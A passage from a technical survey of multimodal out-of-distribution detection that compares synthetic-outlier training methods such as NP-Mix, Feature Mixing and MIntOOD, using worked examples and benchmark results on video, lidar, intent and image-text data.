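|---|---|---|---|
| A2D and DPU | Separate predictions, only in training | Any standard score | Unknown actions |
| Modality-aware detector | Combined prediction and its estimate | Feature distance, logits | Unknown actions |
| Dialogue-image score | Image and dialogue | Label scores | Unknown label, mismatched pairs |
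| Dual-branch detector | Image and class prompts | Distance of image features | Disease and treatment |
| MM-Log | Frozen and adapted CLIP | None | Photographs of unknown classes |
| Odd-one-out | Features of three modalities | None | Attacks on one modality |

None of these tests includes new-domain pairs. Duong and colleagues did test WOOD on such pairs, but only after training it on examples from the same source.

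FlowGuard provides some indirect evidence on image-text pairs. It seems to have flagged unfamiliar pairs from VizWiz barely more often than familiar ones. Its threshold was meant for harmful inputs, so a different threshold might flag more of the VizWiz pairs. But the small difference is what one would expect if ordinary questions about ordinary photographs produce the usual relation between each modality's prediction and the combined one, whichever dataset they come from.

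A second signal helps only if it covers the direction of the shift, and the modality-aware detector's feature distance might not. In the earlier example, one image feature and one text feature each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. They usually rise and fall together, so the variance is 1.8 along the direction (1, 1) and 0.2 along (1, −1). A detector that keeps only the low-variance direction is very sensitive to pairs whose features move apart, but it measures a distance of 0 for the point (4, 4), where both features are 4 standard deviations above their means. The full Mahalanobis distance gives D² = 17.8 and would flag the pair.

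In Doorenbos and colleagues' tests, which contained unknown actions, the low-variance distance did better than the full distance to the nearest class. But the full distance may be safer if a new hospital shifts the image and text features along a direction in which they normally vary together. The dual-branch detector uses such a distance on the image features, which would also keep a long, ordinary report from diluting it.

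A first test could use the clips of 31 UCF101 actions that Dong and colleagues removed from MultiOOD. These are familiar actions from an unfamiliar source, so running the existing detectors on them would show whether comparing predictions misses them while measuring feature distance catches them. A test on X-rays with reports would still be needed, because video and optical flow come from the same camera.

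## Training on synthetic outliers

No score computed from the fused vector h can detect a difference that fusion has removed, but training can change the fusion function F itself. In the earlier example with a gate, if the image's weight were raised from 0.1 to 0.5, the best possible detector would accept about 3% of foreign inputs instead of about 86%.

Ordinary training does little to increase the weight a model gives to image features if the text alone is enough to label the familiar examples. Training on outliers can increase that weight, because the model is then also trained to treat unfamiliar inputs differently from familiar ones.

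### Outlier exposure and entropy

Outlier exposure adds OOD examples, usually from other datasets, to the training data and teaches the model to be uncertain about them. If a classifier chooses among three actions, the target output is (1, 0, 0) for a familiar clip of someone running and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) for an outlier.

One way to reach the even split is to maximize the entropy of the output, H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ. The entropy is 1.10 for (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and 0.39 for (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). Training then minimizes

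L = L_cls − γ·H(p_out),

where L_cls is the classification loss on familiar examples, p_out is the output for an outlier and γ sets the weight of the entropy term.

Real outliers with several matching modalities are hard to collect, so some researchers construct them from the features of familiar examples.

### NP-Mix: blending neighbouring classes

Dong and colleagues introduced NP-Mix together with A2D, their method for pushing the video and optical flow predictions apart. NP-Mix concatenates the video and flow features of each clip and averages them for each action. For a given action, it finds the two other actions with the closest averages and picks one of them at random. It then draws one clip from each action and blends their features Z₁ and Z₂:

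Z̃ = λZ₁ + (1 − λ)Z₂.

The settings make λ fall mostly between 0.3 and 0.7, so the outlier lies in the gap between two classes. Say a running clip has video features (4, 0) and flow features (3, 1), and a walking clip has (0, 4) and (1, 3). Mixing them with λ = 0.6 gives an outlier with video features (2.4, 1.6) and flow features (2.2, 1.8).

The method splits the outlier back into its two parts and gives each part to the classifier for that modality. The loss rewards high entropy in both predictions and a large Hellinger distance between them, but these goals conflict. With four actions, entropy is highest when both classifiers give every action a probability of 0.25, which makes their predictions identical and the distance 0. If the video classifier splits its probability evenly between two actions and the flow classifier does the same with the other two, the average entropy falls from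 1.39 to 0.69, while the distance rises to 1. The sum of entropy and distance rises from 1.39 to 1.69, so the loss favours disagreement over complete uncertainty.

NP-Mix adds little to A2D. On the MultiOOD benchmark's four near-OOD tests, which use video and optical flow, adding NP-Mix to A2D lowered the energy score's average FPR95 from 45.2% to 43.6%. FPR95 fell by 3.3 points on UCF101 but rose by 0.9 points on EPIC-Kitchens. Accuracy on known actions changed by about one point at most.

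Some synthetic outliers made detection worse. On HMDB51, A2D alone had an FPR95 of 39.2%. Adding outliers from Mixup, which blends random pairs of examples, raised it to 42.3%, and adding outliers from another method, NPOS, raised it to 43.1%. Dong and colleagues count both results as improvements because they compare them with the 43.4% of a network trained without A2D.

### Feature Mixing: swapping features between modalities

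*Extremely Simple Multimodal Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Segmentation* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a simpler way to construct outliers, called Feature Mixing. It takes one familiar example, picks N features at random from each modality, and swaps them between the modalities.

Suppose a clip has video features (1, 4, 2, 0) and flow features (7, 5, 9, 6), and N = 2. If the method picks the second and third video features and the first and fourth flow features, the 4 and 2 change places with the 7 and 6:

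| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Video | (1, **4**, **2**, 0) | (1, **7**, **6**, 0) |
| Flow | (**7**, 5, 9, **6**) | (**4**, 5, 9, **2**) |

The outlier is the concatenation (1, 7, 6, 0, 4, 5, 9, 2), and training maximizes the entropy of the prediction for it. If the original values are typical and each feature has a standard deviation of 1, four of the eight features are now 3 or 4 standard deviations from their usual values.

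Liu and colleagues prove that such outliers have a larger squared Mahalanobis distance on average than familiar examples, provided the two modalities have different mean features. But the proof assumes that the features are uncorrelated, and a larger average does not mean that every outlier is unusual. They also prove that an outlier lies at most √(2N)·δ from the familiar example it came from, where δ is the largest difference between any video feature and any flow feature. In the numerical example, the limit is 18 and the actual distance is 7.1. With N = 512, the value they use for video and flow, the limit is 32δ, which does little to guarantee that the outlier stays close.

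#### Video and optical flow

The table shows average far-OOD results with the energy score. Each entry lists FPR95 / AUROC / accuracy on known actions, in per cent. VOS draws outliers from the edges of each class's feature distribution.

| Training | HMDB51 as reference | Kinetics-600 as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.7 / 92.6 / 87.2 | 62.0 / 75.1 / 73.1 |
| Mixup | 24.7 / 94.0 / 86.9 | 57.7 / 76.1 / 73.4 |
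| VOS | 29.4 / 93.3 / 87.3 | 56.9 / 77.6 / 73.1 |
| NP-Mix | 22.7 / 93.9 / 86.9 | 55.3 / 79.1 / 73.7 |
| Feature Mixing | 20.0 / 94.2 / 87.0 | 54.8 / 79.2 / 73.7 |

The outliers probably account for only part of the improvement over standard training. The NP-Mix results are identical to those Dong and colleagues published for NP-Mix combined with A2D, so the other methods in the table presumably used A2D as well.

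Changing the score worked about as well as training on synthetic outliers. With standard training, ViM had an FPR95 of 16.7% with HMDB51 as the reference, and GEN had 54.9% with Kinetics-600. Evidently the standard network had kept much of the difference between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, but the energy score did not capture it. Combining the two approaches worked better still, lowering ViM's FPR95 to 11.8% after training with A2D and NP-Mix.

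Feature Mixing is much faster than most alternatives. It took 0.058 seconds to create 2,048 outliers with 4,352 features each, compared with 0.545 seconds for NP-Mix and 152 seconds for VOS.

#### Camera and lidar

Liu and colleagues also tested Feature Mixing on driving scenes, using camera images and lidar, a laser scanner that records the surroundings as a cloud of points. The task is to label every point and flag those that belong to unknown objects. Each cell gives FPR95 / AUROC / mean overlap between predicted and true regions for known classes, in per cent:

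| Collection | Standard | NP-Mix | Feature Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticKITTI | 53.4 / 87.0 / 61.4 | 48.6 / 90.9 / 60.4 | 38.1 / 91.5 / 61.2 |
| nuScenes | 47.6 / 82.6 / 76.8 | 41.7 / 84.9 / 76.2 | 40.5 / 86.8 / 77.6 |
| CARLA-OOD | 98.8 / 57.2 / 61.8 | 41.8 / 88.5 / 62.6 | 25.9 / 93.0 / 63.4 |

Here the researchers list A2D separately, so the gains come from the outliers. In SemanticKITTI and nuScenes, the "unknown" objects are vehicles, which also appear unlabeled in the training scenes, and the researchers warn that the model may have learned about them. To avoid this problem, they built CARLA-OOD by placing 34 kinds of new object in simulated streets. The largest gain came on this dataset, but it has only 245 scenes, and the training scenes come from the same simulator.

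On SemanticKITTI, adding the camera to lidar raised the FPR95 from 47.0% to 53.4% with standard training, but lowered it from 46.4% to 38.1% with Feature Mixing. For lidar alone, Feature Mixing swaps features between two halves of the same vector. One would expect this pattern if combining the inputs made some unknown objects harder to detect and training on outliers corrected the problem. The AUROC results are less clear, because adding the camera raised the AUROC slightly even with standard training, from 85.8% to 87.0%.

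### MIntOOD: text, video and audio

The networks that Liu and colleagues trained concatenate their features, so fusion itself discards nothing. MIntOOD sums its features instead, which can discard differences. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Classification and Out-of-distribution Detection for Multimodal Intent Understanding*, designed it to recognize a speaker's intent, such as complaining or comforting, from the words, video and sound of a short scene. Of these methods, it is the closest to a model of images and text.

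To make an outlier, MIntOOD takes three familiar scenes that together cover at least two intents and blends their text, video and audio features, using random weights that add up to 1. The blending happens before the features reach the trainable encoders. The encoders turn the blended features into one vector per modality, and the system adds these vectors using weights it computes for each scene. Training on the outliers can therefore change the encoders, the fusion weights and the fused vector.

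MIntOOD trains a classifier to distinguish familiar scenes from outliers instead of maximizing entropy. A contrastive loss also pulls fused vectors with the same intent together and pushes each outlier away from everything else. The detector then computes the Mahalanobis distance from the fused vector to the nearest class mean.

The table gives the AUROC in per cent. Every system uses this kind of distance score:

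| Collection | Text only | Six existing fusion methods | MIntOOD, text only | MIntOOD, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIntRec | 76.2 | 73.4–75.9 | 79.0 | 80.5 |
| MELD-DA | 67.4 | 64.6–74.5 | 73.4 | 77.0 |
| IEMOCAP-DA | 87.9 | 71.7–88.8 | 94.6 | 97.2 |

On MIntRec, all six existing fusion methods were worse than text alone at detecting unknown intents, and on IEMOCAP-DA five of the six were. With MIntOOD, adding video and audio helped on all three datasets. MIntOOD's FPR95 was 67.6%, 72.1% and 13.1%, and it was slightly more accurate on known intents than the existing methods.

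It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the synthetic outliers, because Zhang and colleagues report no version without them. Removing the classifier that separates them from familiar scenes lowered the AUROC by 2.1, 2.6 and 0.4 points, but that version still used outliers in the contrastive loss. Another version removed only the contrastive loss and kept the classifier. The IEMOCAP-DA result is based on only 70 outliers, which may be easy to recognize because, as the researchers suggest, some lack text.

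Zhang and colleagues also trained MIntOOD on real outliers from a different collection. The AUROC was 78.6%, 74.6% and 96.5%, each lower than with synthetic outliers. This may be because MIntRec contains scenes from the series *Superstore*, while the real outliers used with it came from *Friends*. A classifier could separate the two by recognizing the series, which does not help it find unknown intents within *Superstore*. The same shortcut might help detect new-domain pairs, but the test contained none.

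### Synthetic outliers for CLIP

Tamang and colleagues describe training on auxiliary or synthetic outliers as one of the main directions in OOD detection with vision-language models. The outliers are usually images. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), researchers have made them by cropping familiar images, adding random perturbations, or blending examples. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an FPR95 11.13 points lower than that of earlier methods in tests on ImageNet and other image collections.

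*Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used LLaVA to suggest names of classes that out-of-distribution images might belong to, and added these to CLIP's list of classes without any training. When LLaVA was given an in-distribution image, its suggestions were too close to that image to help with very different ones, so the researchers first used another model to generate an out-of-distribution image. With birds, cars, food and pets as in-distribution data, the FPR95 averaged 1.43%, compared with 1.59% for scoring images by their largest logit without outlier names.

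None of these tests pairs an image with its own caption. There may be no published method that constructs matching image-text pairs from a new source and tests whether training on them helps detect real ones.

### Outliers of a kind missing from training

A model trained on synthetic outliers may learn to recognize how they were made, which is the main objection to using them. NP-Mix and MIntOOD blend familiar examples, so their outliers lie between those examples. Feature Mixing creates outliers by putting values where they do not belong. An X-ray from Indiana paired with its own report may not resemble either kind of outlier.

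Suppose again that one image feature and one text feature usually rise and fall together, and an Indiana pair shifts both by 4 standard deviations in the same direction. Blending would not produce this pair, because it lies outside the range of familiar examples. A swap that breaks the usual relation between the features would not produce it either. Training may therefore leave the model's confidence about this pair unchanged, and the ReLU result shows that confidence can stay high far from the training data. Outliers built from features also cannot contain differences that the encoders have removed.

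Some tests suggest that training on synthetic outliers helps detect unknown inputs that the outliers were not designed to resemble. Besides vehicles, Liu and colleagues treated three other groups of classes in SemanticKITTI as unknown. Adding Feature Mixing to A2D lowered the FPR95 from 71.2% to 36.3% for ground surfaces, from 23.5% to 18.1% for structures and from 38.0% to 20.6% for vegetation and terrain. The method uses no examples labelled as unknown, so it was not adapted to any of these groups. But all of these tests use withheld classes and the same sensors, so they don't show whether the improvement extends to other kinds of distribution shift.

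*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) tested the effect of withholding outlier types from training. Its training images contain generated objects from 90 classes, 20 of which also occur in the test sets. Performance fell when the researchers removed those 20 classes. They attribute the drop to lower diversity, not to the lost overlap with the test data. Removing 20 classes that do not occur in the test sets would help distinguish these explanations.

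Diversity also mattered in a study of text, *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025). Synthetic outliers sometimes generalized better than real ones, and when they did not, more varied training data narrowed the gap. For images, whether synthetic outliers outperform real ones can depend on the measure. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) compares 100,000 generated outliers with 300,000 real ones. The familiar data came from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. The generated outliers gave a better FPR95 (40.3% against 54.3%) but a slightly worse AUROC (90.2% against 91.3%).

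Training on the wrong kind of outlier can also do harm. For example, Lee, Cheon and Han found that fine-tuning BUTD on film reviews made it much worse at detecting foreign photographs. To imitate pairs from a new domain, it might be better to change the look of an X-ray and the phrasing of its report while keeping the medical findings the same. Testing would then require real pairs from a hospital that contributed no training data.

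However, maximizing entropy on such pairs would teach the model to be uncertain about cases it could answer well, because the image and the report still support a correct answer. A separate familiarity classifier, as in WOOD and MIntOOD, could flag the pair without making the model less certain of its answer.
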